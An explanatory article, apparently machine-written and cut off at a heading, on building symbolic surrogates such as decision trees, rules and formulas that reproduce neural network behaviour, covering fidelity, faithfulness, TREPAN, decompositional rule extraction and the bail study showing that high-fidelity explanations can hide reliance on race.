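# Symbolic models that reproduce the behaviour of neural networks

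## What it means for a symbolic model to reproduce a network

A symbolic model is made of discrete parts that a person can read, such as the branches of a decision tree, the lines of a program or the terms of an equation. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from thousands to billions of numbers, which an automatic training procedure sets and which no one can read as statements about anything. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to write symbolic models that reproduce what a trained network does, so that people can check its decisions, correct them or learn from them. It is hard to judge how far these attempts have succeeded, because papers use the same few words in different senses and a model that explains very little can score high on the usual measure of success.

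### What a trained network computes

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a network small enough to describe in full. It takes the two coordinates of a point on a plane and returns the probability that the point belongs to one of two classes. It has two layers of 50 units, called neurons, between input and output. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero). The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input and goes to every neuron in the next layer. The network has 2,751 weights and constants: 150 for the first layer, 2,550 for the second and 51 for the output. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, here 2,000 points. They then stay fixed, so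 the network is a function in the mathematical sense and always gives the same probability for the same two coordinates.

Anyone who has the file can print all 2,751 numbers and follow the arithmetic by hand, but they won't find reasons for the network's outputs. A reason for refusing a loan might be that the applicant's debts exceed a year's income, whereas a weight of −0.37 between two neurons has no such meaning. The weight's position in the file has no meaning either, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same. Gesina Schwalbe, in the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), describes what a network has learned as "sub-symbolic" for this reason.

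Activations look more promising, since a neuron might respond to one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If changing its activation also pushed the network's output towards or away from blue things, one could fairly call it a neuron for blue. Many neurons fail this test because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things people see as unrelated. Researchers therefore often look for patterns spread across many neurons.

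Such a pattern may represent a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a category or quantity that people use in their own reasoning, such as "debt" or "blue". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include units of information that have no natural human description. The narrower sense is more useful for judging symbolic models, because it leaves open whether a network's features match any human concepts.

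### Surrogates and their size

A surrogate is a simpler model that someone builds to give the same outputs as a trained network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) writes the task as a trade-off. Given a network *h*, choose from a class of readable models the surrogate *g* that minimises

$$L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where *L* measures disagreement with the network, *R* measures the surrogate's size, and λ sets the price of size. At a price of zero, nothing stops the surrogate from growing until it copies every quirk of the network. At a very high price it shrinks to a single constant answer. The correct answers play no part in the formula: the surrogate learns from the network's outputs, mistakes included.

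Researchers measure a symbolic model's complexity by its size, counted in tree nodes, program lines, equation terms or interactions (joint effects of several inputs). Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and found 51 that measure an explanation's size. These counts are crude, because ten tree nodes and ten equation terms are not equally easy to read. But without some limit on size, reproducing a network is trivial, because a list of inputs and the network's answers matches the network perfectly on those inputs.

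A global surrogate covers all inputs of interest, while a local surrogate covers only a single input and its variations. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is the best-known local method. To explain why a network refused a loan, for example, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of the applicant's details, run the network on each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The hope is that a complicated function is almost linear near a single input, so that a very small model can approximate it there.

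### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For classification, where the output is one of a few categories, the usual figure is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. For regression, where the output is a number, it is R squared, computed against the network's outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

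Here *f* is the network, *g* is the surrogate and *f̄* is the network's average output over the inputs considered. A perfect copy scores one, a surrogate no better than always predicting the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. For local surrogates, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that weights inputs by their closeness to the one being explained.

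Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer, whether or not the network gives the same one. Copying a network's mistake therefore raises a surrogate's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

Faithfulness is a stronger property than either. Beyond agreement of outputs, it is how far the surrogate's internal steps correspond to the causes at work inside the network. This word is also used inconsistently in the literature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls a surrogate "faithful" when its outputs equal those of the original on every input in the domain, which is perfect fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues separate "output faithfulness" from "internal faithfulness". They count 34 sources that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's, and three that compare how the two models arrive at them.

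*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models in pairs on yes/no questions about short passages. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured "yes", then how much this changed when they deleted one sentence at a time. Across pairs, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agreed on an answer often relied on different sentences. Even the agreement on answers was partly superficial. For one pair, it fell from 0.66 to 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers separated questions whose correct answer was true from those whose correct answer was false. None of the models was symbolic, so the result applies to trees and equations only by analogy.

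Burger found something similar with LIME's weighted sums, fitted to a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicts income from census records. Shuffling columns of the data used for fitting changed which input ranked as most important in 16 to 20% of cases, but barely changed how well the sums agreed with the forest on new records. Surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can therefore give different explanations of the same decision.

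### A loan example

Suppose a bank knows the right answer, yes or no, for 1,000 past loan applications. A network gives the right answer on 900 of them. A decision tree built to imitate the network agrees with it on 950, so the tree's fidelity is 95%.

These figures do not determine the tree's accuracy. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the two models is right in each of the 50 disagreements. If the network is right in *a* of them, the tree loses *a* of the network's 900 correct answers and gains 50 − *a*, which leaves it with 900 − *a* + (50 − *a*) = 950 − 2*a*. Its accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85% (when *a* is 50) to 95% (when *a* is 0), compared with the network's 90%.

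The 50 disagreements may also be concentrated in one group of applicants. If 60 of the applicants are self-employed and every disagreement concerns one of them, the tree matches the network on all 940 other applicants but on only 10 of the 60, a fidelity of 17% for the self-employed. If the bank used the tree to explain its decisions, five out of six self-employed applicants would receive an explanation of a decision that the network did not make.

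Milder versions of this occur in real data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between demographic groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it fell as much as 21% below the average.

Fidelity can also mislead when the network gives one answer much more often than the other. Suppose the network approves 950 of the 1,000 applicants. The rule "always approve" then agrees with it 950 times and scores 95%, the same as the tree, but contains no information about why the network refuses anyone. Dembinsky and colleagues record the practice of computing fidelity separately for each answer when data are unbalanced. Under this practice, the rule scores 100% on the network's approvals and 0% on its refusals.

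### Which inputs the figure comes from

As a more general remedy, Burger proposes reporting how much better a surrogate matches the network than a stated, simple reference predictor does. The measure, Target-Model Skill, is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's average squared disagreement with the network to the reference predictor's. In the loan example, the tree's skill is zero if the reference is "always say yes". If the reference is the network's own average output on the same inputs, the skill is the R squared given above.

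Burger used this measure to show how much a fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to calculate it. Burger picked 50 points where the two-input network's output lay between 0.49 and 0.51, on the boundary between the two classes, and built a local surrogate for each. Each surrogate was a logistic regression, a model that draws one straight boundary. Burger fitted it to 3,000 random points around the chosen one and used another 4,500 points for testing.

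| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 and over | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All test points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Overall skill was 0.74, but near the point that each surrogate was supposed to explain, skill was only 0.26 and the disagreement was twice the overall figure. The overall score is an average over all the test points, and fewer than one in twenty fell close to the point being explained. Burger chose points on the boundary of a toy problem, where a straight line probably has most trouble, so the size of the contrast may not be typical. But any such average depends on where the test points fall. This also weakens the reading in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which takes high R squared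 on samples around an input as a sign that the explanation is trustworthy there.

Test inputs can also be impossible, in which case agreement describes the model's behaviour on cases that cannot occur. When Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of the census records, about 73% of the records broke physical constraints, mostly through negative capital gains or losses. Probability explains most of these violations. If both values start at zero, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative three times in four.

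The opposite risk is that the test inputs are too similar to the training inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with simplified versions of them. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on systematically different ones.

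In principle, a surrogate can avoid the problem by matching the original model on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any collection of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs everywhere. However, even checking whether a given tree always produces the same outputs as a given collection is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The survey also describes intermediate options, such as requiring exact agreement only in regions where real data occur.

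### Querying a network and reading its internals

Everything up to this point needs only queries, which means sending inputs and comparing the outputs. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural study and contrast it with mechanistic study, which examines the weights and activations. Querying works even on a network that its owner keeps behind a commercial interface. It can establish fidelity but not faithfulness, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, one program may add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time while another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and no query can distinguish them.

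Researchers with access to the network's internals can go further in two ways. They can build the symbolic model from the network's parts, as DeepRED does by turning connections into if-then rules and simplifying them. Or they can run an intervention, which means changing a value inside a model and observing the effect on its output. Interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, is how often a network and a proposed algorithm still give the same output after researchers replace matching internal values in both with those from another input. Barez and colleagues warn that, even with this access, an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

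### Three questions for every case

To assess any claim that a symbolic model reproduces a network, a reader needs to know how large the model is, on which inputs it matches the network, and who supplied its vocabulary.

The size shows whether a person could use the model and whether it is much more than a list of answers. The inputs determine which cases the fidelity figure covers. Yao and colleagues put the slice of data first in their checklist for reporting explanations, before the type of surrogate and the score.

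The vocabulary of a symbolic model gets less attention. The loan tree uses income and debt because the bank's database has columns with those names. A tree built on the raw pixels of a photograph would have no comparable terms. In symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, the researcher decides in advance which variables and operations the formula may contain. Even work that starts from a network's internals brings in human categories. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites researchers who traced computations inside a language model and then sorted its features by hand into "supernodes" to make the diagrams intelligible. A symbolic model may closely match a network using terms its builder chose, but the match alone is not evidence that the network represents anything those terms name.

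## Decision trees and rules from classifiers

Neural networks that classify tabular data, such as hospital records or loan files, are the easiest to describe in symbols because the symbols can be the column names. Even so, researchers have had to choose between rules short enough to read and rules that match the network closely.

### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-learning program starts from examples whose classes are known. It looks for the test on a single input, such as "blood pressure above 140", that best separates the classes, divides the examples by that test, and repeats the search in each branch. A few levels down, a branch may hold only a handful of examples, so the program has very little evidence for choosing the next test.

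Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this shortage disappears when the aim is to copy a network, because the network can label any number of invented examples. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle, which it can query at will. It first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. Then, before choosing the test at each branch, it invents as many examples as it needs to have at least 1,000 labelled ones there.

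The inputs TREPAN invents for a branch must satisfy every condition on the path to it, such as "over 60" and "no chest pain" for patients. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each value at random from a distribution estimated from the matching column of the training data. It draws the columns separately, which preserves how common each value is but not which values occur together, so some invented patients will combine values that no real patient has.

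TREPAN's tests have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". For example, "at least 2 of: *a* is true, *b* is false, *c* is true" covers three combinations, which an ordinary tree would need several branches to express. This form suits neural networks because a neuron also adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. To build a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, as long as each change separates the classes better.

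Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead always expands the node *n* with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. It goes ahead of a node that only 5% of inputs reach, with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. If growth stops early, the tree has already dealt with the most common disagreements.

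A node becomes a leaf when the network assigns almost all inputs reaching it to the same class. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs belonged to one class. They also capped every tree at 15 internal nodes (points where the tree applies a test).

The TREPAN experiments covered four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters in DNA (468 examples), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and classifying voting records from the US Congress (435 examples). The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, the standard tree learner C4.5 learned from the correct answers. All percentages below come from real examples held back from training.

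| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer nodes, but one *m*-of-*n* test can list many conditions, so node counts understate their size. The heart-disease tree had slightly more conditions than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5), while the protein tree had far fewer (36 against 155).

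The promoter tree has lower fidelity than accuracy. It disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the test examples. By the same arithmetic as in the loan example, the network was correct and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of the test examples, and the reverse was true on about 5.6%. Every disagreement is an error in the tree's account of the network's decisions, even though the tree gave the correct answer in about four in ten of them.

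It is also unclear how much the invented queries contributed to TREPAN's advantage, because Craven and Shavlik did not test a tree that learned only from the network's answers to the training examples. The form of the tests does not explain the advantage, since a third learner, ID2-of-3, also used *m*-of-*n* tests but learned from the correct answers, and it did about as well as C4.5.

### Rules taken layer by layer

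TREPAN is a pedagogical method, meaning that it treats the network as a black box. Decompositional methods use the network's hidden layers, which combine the raw inputs into new quantities. A rule about those quantities might be much simpler than a rule about the inputs.

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) designed *DeepRED* for networks with several hidden layers. The method works backwards from the output. It runs the training examples through the network, records the activation of every hidden neuron, and fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. That tree might yield the rule "if *h₂* > 0.5 and *h₁* ≤ 0.6, then class 1".

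Conditions on hidden neurons are hard for a reader to interpret, so DeepRED fits another tree for each condition to predict from the previous layer whether it holds. In an example with one hidden layer, *h₂* > 0.5 holds when input *i₀* > 0.5, when *i₀* ≤ 0.5 and input *i₁* = *a*, or when *i₀* ≤ 0.5 and *i₁* = *b*. DeepRED replaces the condition with each of these cases, so one rule becomes three. In a deeper network, it repeats this step until only inputs remain, deleting self-contradictory rules along the way.

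The number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. If *h₁* ≤ 0.6 also has three descriptions, the original rule becomes nine rules. A rule with five conditions, each with four descriptions, becomes 4⁵ = 1,024 rules, and all their conditions must then be replaced at the next layer down.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) keeps this plan in its method, REM-D, but uses a newer tree learner and replaces conditions earlier to save memory. The team applied REM-D to two networks that classify breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes. The rules agreed with the networks on 88.4% and 92.6% of test patients. The median rule sets had 137 and 103 rules, and a typical rule had four or five conditions. One of the simplest rules classifies a tumour as ductal if the activity of the gene CDH1 is above 0.4 and that of OTUD6B is above 0.35. A doctor can check a rule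 like that, but probably cannot keep a hundred in mind.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, an algorithm that keeps the number of rules from multiplying. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits a separate set of rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each of these rules, it then marks every training example according to whether it satisfies all the rule's conditions, and fits new rules that predict this mark from the inputs. A rule with five conditions therefore needs one new fit instead of five, and the numbers of resulting rules are added instead of multiplied. The final answer is a majority vote among the rules from all the layers.

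They compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a pedagogical baseline, the tree learner C5.0, which saw only the inputs and the network's answers.

| Task | Baseline: fidelity | Baseline: rules | REM-D: fidelity | REM-D: rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR problem | 53.0% | 1 | 88.2% | 3,337 | 91.4% | 87 |
| Tumour receptor type | 93.0% | 22 | 92.3% | 1,573 | 94.7% | 48 |
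| Tumour tissue type | 89.3% | 13 | 89.4% | 71 | 89.4% | 30 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 85.4% | 58 | 81.1% | 3,617 | 87.4% | 396 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.1% | 151 | 87.3% | 1,183 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% | 468 | 4.0% | 13,144 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

The hidden layers helped greatly on the XOR problem, which has ten random inputs and a class that depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above one half. An ordinary tree learner cannot find a useful first split, because splitting on either of these inputs alone leaves the classes evenly mixed in both halves. The network has already combined the two inputs, so rules based on its hidden layers can capture the pattern. Zilke and colleagues built an eight-input version of the problem by hand for the same reason, and DeepRED succeeded on it.

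On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points over the baseline and lost almost five on letters, while using two to ten times as many rules. The figures for tissue type are not very informative, because 91.3% of those patients have the more common type. Giving everyone that diagnosis would be about as accurate as the network, which scored 91.2%.

Access to the hidden layers does not make the rules faithful either. DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE all fit trees to recorded activations, which shows correlations across the training examples but not what causes the network's answer. ECLAIRE also handles the layers without regard to their order, and its final vote does not correspond to anything in the network.

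### Exact trees and their size

Some networks have a decision tree that matches them on every possible input. Their neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is off and outputs zero when the sum it computes is negative. Otherwise it is on and outputs the sum unchanged. For a fixed set of on units, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Suppose a network has one input *x* and two units, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and outputs their sum. Only the first unit is on when *x* is positive, so the output is *x*, and only the second is on when *x* is negative, so the output is −*x*. The network therefore computes the absolute value of *x*, and a tree with the single test "is *x* above zero?" reproduces it exactly.

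Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees*, convert networks of any depth into equivalent decision trees. The tree tests the units one at a time, layer by layer, and each leaf holds the weighted sum for one pattern of on and off units. With *k* hidden units, the tree can have 2ᵏ leaves.

Many of those patterns never occur, as in the example, where both units cannot be on together. Geometry gives the limit for a single layer. With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, so the patterns correspond to the pieces into which the lines cut the plane. Before any line there is one piece. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, and it adds one more piece than the number of lines it crosses. The first line therefore adds 1 piece, the second at most 2, and the tenth at most 10,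 which makes 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. For *k* units and *d* inputs, the limit is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{k}{i}$$

For ten units and two inputs, this is again 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, far below the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns. But with ten inputs, ten units can produce all 1,024 patterns, and 100 units can produce about 19 trillion. Later layers divide the pieces further. A trained network may have far fewer pieces than these upper limits, but a tree that matches the network exactly for every input needs a leaf for every piece that has its own weighted sum.

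Nguyen and colleagues converted small networks, with two hidden layers of five units, into decision trees for 16 public datasets. The trees were exactly as accurate as the networks. After pruning, they averaged between 10 and 81 leaves, depending on the dataset, and reaching a leaf meant checking 9 to 11 inequalities.

One of these networks judges from the red, green and blue values of a pixel whether it shows human skin. A rule from an ordinary tree fitted to the network's answers calls a pixel skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. A rule from the exact tree has eleven conditions, of which this is the first:

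$$-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > -5.23$$

The ordinary trees were 86.8% accurate on average, against 94.4% for the networks and the exact trees.

The exact tree has perfect fidelity, and it is also faithful, because each of its tests checks the state of a unit in the network. It still explains little to a person, because the weighted sums are the network's own features and have no names. The reader sees much the same numbers as before, rearranged.

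*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* reaches the same decomposition with a technique from software verification. It rewrites the network as a program of if-then-else branches and simple arithmetic, then follows every path through the program. The number of paths is usually the bottleneck here too, so the paper proposes carrying out only part of the analysis.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

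Another approach is to restrict the network during training so that it ends up as a formula. The logic of Jan Łukasiewicz makes this possible, because it allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and defines its operations by simple arithmetic:

$$x \text{ and } y = \max(0,\, x+y-1) \qquad x \text{ or } y = \min(1,\, x+y) \qquad \text{not } x = 1-x$$

A neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, can compute "and", "or" and "not" exactly. With two weights of 1, a constant of −1 gives "and" and a constant of 0 gives "or". A single weight of −1 with a constant of 1 gives "not". If training leaves every neuron in one of these forms, one can write down the network's formula by following its connections, without a surrogate.

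Training rarely produces a network that can be read off exactly as a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compared three ways of pushing the weights to whole numbers on six small public datasets, with ten runs each, and only one formula could be read off without further approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem with 17 yes/no inputs, and amounts to "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour". It was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but the method that found it averaged only 71.4% on that problem. Across all methods and datasets, average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%.

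Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula with five inputs and an accuracy of 85%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, where the training method behind the formula scores 60.0% on that dataset in each of ten runs. The other two methods averaged 57% and 61%. TREPAN's trees had reached 81.8% on the same Cleveland patient records in 1995, though with a different split into training and test cases. For now, making networks of this kind yield an exact formula greatly reduces their accuracy, even on small problems.

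### Random queries without the training data

TREPAN needs the training data to estimate which input values are common. If privacy rules or commercial secrecy make the data unavailable, whoever builds the surrogate has to query the network with random inputs. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, show that the resulting surrogate can match the network poorly on real data. Their network predicts whether credit-card clients in Taiwan will default, using 23 columns of personal details and payment history. They generated 10,000 artificial clients, had the network label them, and fitted a tree to the labels. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but only 25.3% of the real ones.

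The tree's first test was whether a certain past payment exceeded 373,000, which was true for only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Of the others, 29,928 ended up in a single leaf, which predicted default. Someone without the real data would have seen only the 82.7% figure and had no reason to suspect a problem.

This tree was an unlucky draw, since ten repetitions of the same sampling procedure averaged 69.2% fidelity. It predicted default for practically everyone and agreed with the network about 25% of the time, so the network must predict default for about 25% of clients. Always predicting "no default" would therefore agree with the network about 75% of the time. Neither the 69.2% average nor the 74.8% average for trees fitted to uniformly random inputs is better than that.

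Marton and colleagues train a second network, the I-Net, to translate a classifier's weights into a small decision tree without querying the classifier. Over eight datasets, the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2% fidelity, while trees built from randomly sampled inputs averaged 60 to 73% across the three sampling methods. On the credit data, the I-Net's tree scored 75.8%, only about one percentage point higher than always giving the same answer.

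### The bail study

An explanation can agree closely with a classifier on real data and still hide what the classifier relies on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether such an explanation could persuade people to trust a classifier they would otherwise reject.

They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 columns on each person. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime. First, they asked 47 law students which columns such a system should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

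Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two columns the students wanted most. One of its rules for African American defendants, for instance, classified men who paid no rent as risky. This "black box" was itself a set of rules, not a neural network, so the researchers could show it to some of the students and find out whether they would trust it if they knew how it worked.

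Next, they made three rule sets that imitated the classifier, using a search that rewards short rules and agreement with the classifier's answers. They kept race and gender out of an explanation by removing every candidate rule that mentioned either. To include the columns the students wanted, they added a reward for using them.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier or one of the three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

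| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

All four groups judged the same classifier, and the explanations they saw hardly differed in fidelity. Trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, as the students' written reasons confirm, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. The percentages are rough because only about ten students saw each version, and the participants were law students rather than judges, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too wide for a few individual answers to explain.

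Such explanations are possible because columns in real data are correlated. In a minimal example from Lakkaraju and Bastani, two columns, *x₁* and *x₂*, always have the same value. The classifier outputs yes when *x₂* is at least zero, and the explanation predicts yes when *x₁* is at least zero. The two match in every case that can occur, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation omits the only column the classifier uses.

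The correlation need not be perfect. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier. Let *r* be the share in which the best model without the forbidden columns disagrees with it, and let *a* be the extra error from also keeping those columns out of an explanation of that model. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that some explanation without the forbidden columns disagrees with the classifier in at most

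$$e + 2r + a$$

of all cases. If *e* and *r* are 1% and *a* is 0.5%, an explanation that never mentions race can still have a fidelity of at least 96.5%. All this takes is that the other columns, such as postcode, largely reveal a person's race.

The researchers deliberately searched for misleading explanations, but a method that only maximises fidelity does nothing to prevent them. When two columns are nearly interchangeable, it may use either one.

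A direct test of whether the classifier uses race would be to change a defendant's recorded race, leave everything else alone, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This requires access to the classifier, not just the explanation. It also requires inputs that break the correlations in the data, and inputs of that kind misled the credit-default tree. If *x₁* and *x₂* varied independently, as they do when TREPAN generates examples, the two rules in the minimal example would agree only half the time. Realistic inputs are therefore better for measuring how often a surrogate matches the model in practice, but unrealistic ones can be necessary for finding out which features the model uses.

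Letting people ask more questions also seems to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six further students a tool that could show how the classifier treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one trusted the classifier.

### Transparent models from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of explaining black-box models. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, while an imperfect one gives some people a false account of the decision about them, usually without anyone knowing which people. Leandro cites this argument as a reason for building networks that turn into formulas.

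The accuracy lost by following Rudin's advice and using a transparent model varies widely. When Nguyen and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees directly on their 16 datasets, the trees were more accurate than the networks on six. The trees scored 99.9% against the networks' 94.4% on the skin data, but only 79.3% against 95.1% on the *balance* data. These networks were very small, with ten hidden units, which favours the trees. In the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a tree trained on the letter data reached 63.1% and the network 95%. Trees are only one kind of transparent model, so these gaps overstate the loss if another kind is more accurate. It is sensible to try a transparent model on a given task before assuming that it will do worse.

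Defenders of surrogates can reply that complex models are often more accurate, and that people need some way to check them before use. Lakkaraju and Bastani themselves give these reasons for explaining black boxes. The reply is strongest for outside auditors, such as regulators or defendants' lawyers, who have to examine a system that someone else chose. A transparent alternative might prove that the court could have used a better system, but it would not explain why the existing one rated a particular defendant as risky. Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model, and it can be right even though auditors still have to explain the models in use. But a misleading surrogate harms auditors most, so fidelity alone is not enough for an audit.

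A different mistake is to treat a surrogate as a guide to the world that the network learned about. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines this mistake using the simplest surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs. Its linearity score measures how close the network is to being linear, and is calculated as the R squared between the network's outputs and those of a weighted sum fitted to imitate them. The paper tests this on a dataset of medical insurance costs.

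| Model | R squared against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitated the network well, with a linearity score of 0.92, but it predicted the costs worse than a weighted sum fitted directly to the actual costs. This is partly unavoidable, because that sum is by definition the best one for the data it was fitted to, so a surrogate of the same form cannot beat it there. Whatever raises the network from 0.78 to 0.87 is nonlinear, and a linear surrogate leaves it out however high its fidelity.

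The fall to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both sums were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the gap between them would mean that most of the network's remaining error was linear, and that adding a weighted sum to the network's output would raise its score to about 0.98. That is implausible for a network already trained on these data, so some of the drop probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or divided the data.

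In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. A weighted sum served as the surrogate and matched the network's predictions with an R squared of about 0.65, both in that range and in the richest tenth. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.20 larger than the network's, which was 0.52. In the richest tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93, and the surrogate's was 0.09 smaller than that. The surrogate's fidelity to the network therefore did not show which model predicted prices better.

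## Python code from recurrent networks

Trees and rules need inputs with a fixed set of columns, but sentences and strings of digits can have any length. A program handles such sequences with a loop that runs the same lines for each item. A recurrent neural network (RNN) also repeats one computation for each item, so it is a natural candidate for translation into code.

### Hidden states and finite-state machines

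An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state and computes an output from it:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i) \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th symbol, *hᵢ* is the hidden state after it, and *yᵢ* is the output. The functions *f* and *g* stay fixed after training. The network carries forward only the hidden state, so two sequences that lead to the same hidden state get the same outputs for any symbols that follow.

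A finite-state machine, or automaton, works the same way but has finitely many states, so one can write *f* and *g* as tables. For example, a machine that reports whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state at every 1 and keeps the same state at every 0.

Each hidden state of an RNN is a list of decimal numbers, so there are too many possible states to list in a table. But training may push the hidden states into a few tight groups, where all the states in a group lead to the same behaviour. If so, the groups are the states of a finite-state machine that computes the same thing as the network.

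### Learning an automaton from queries

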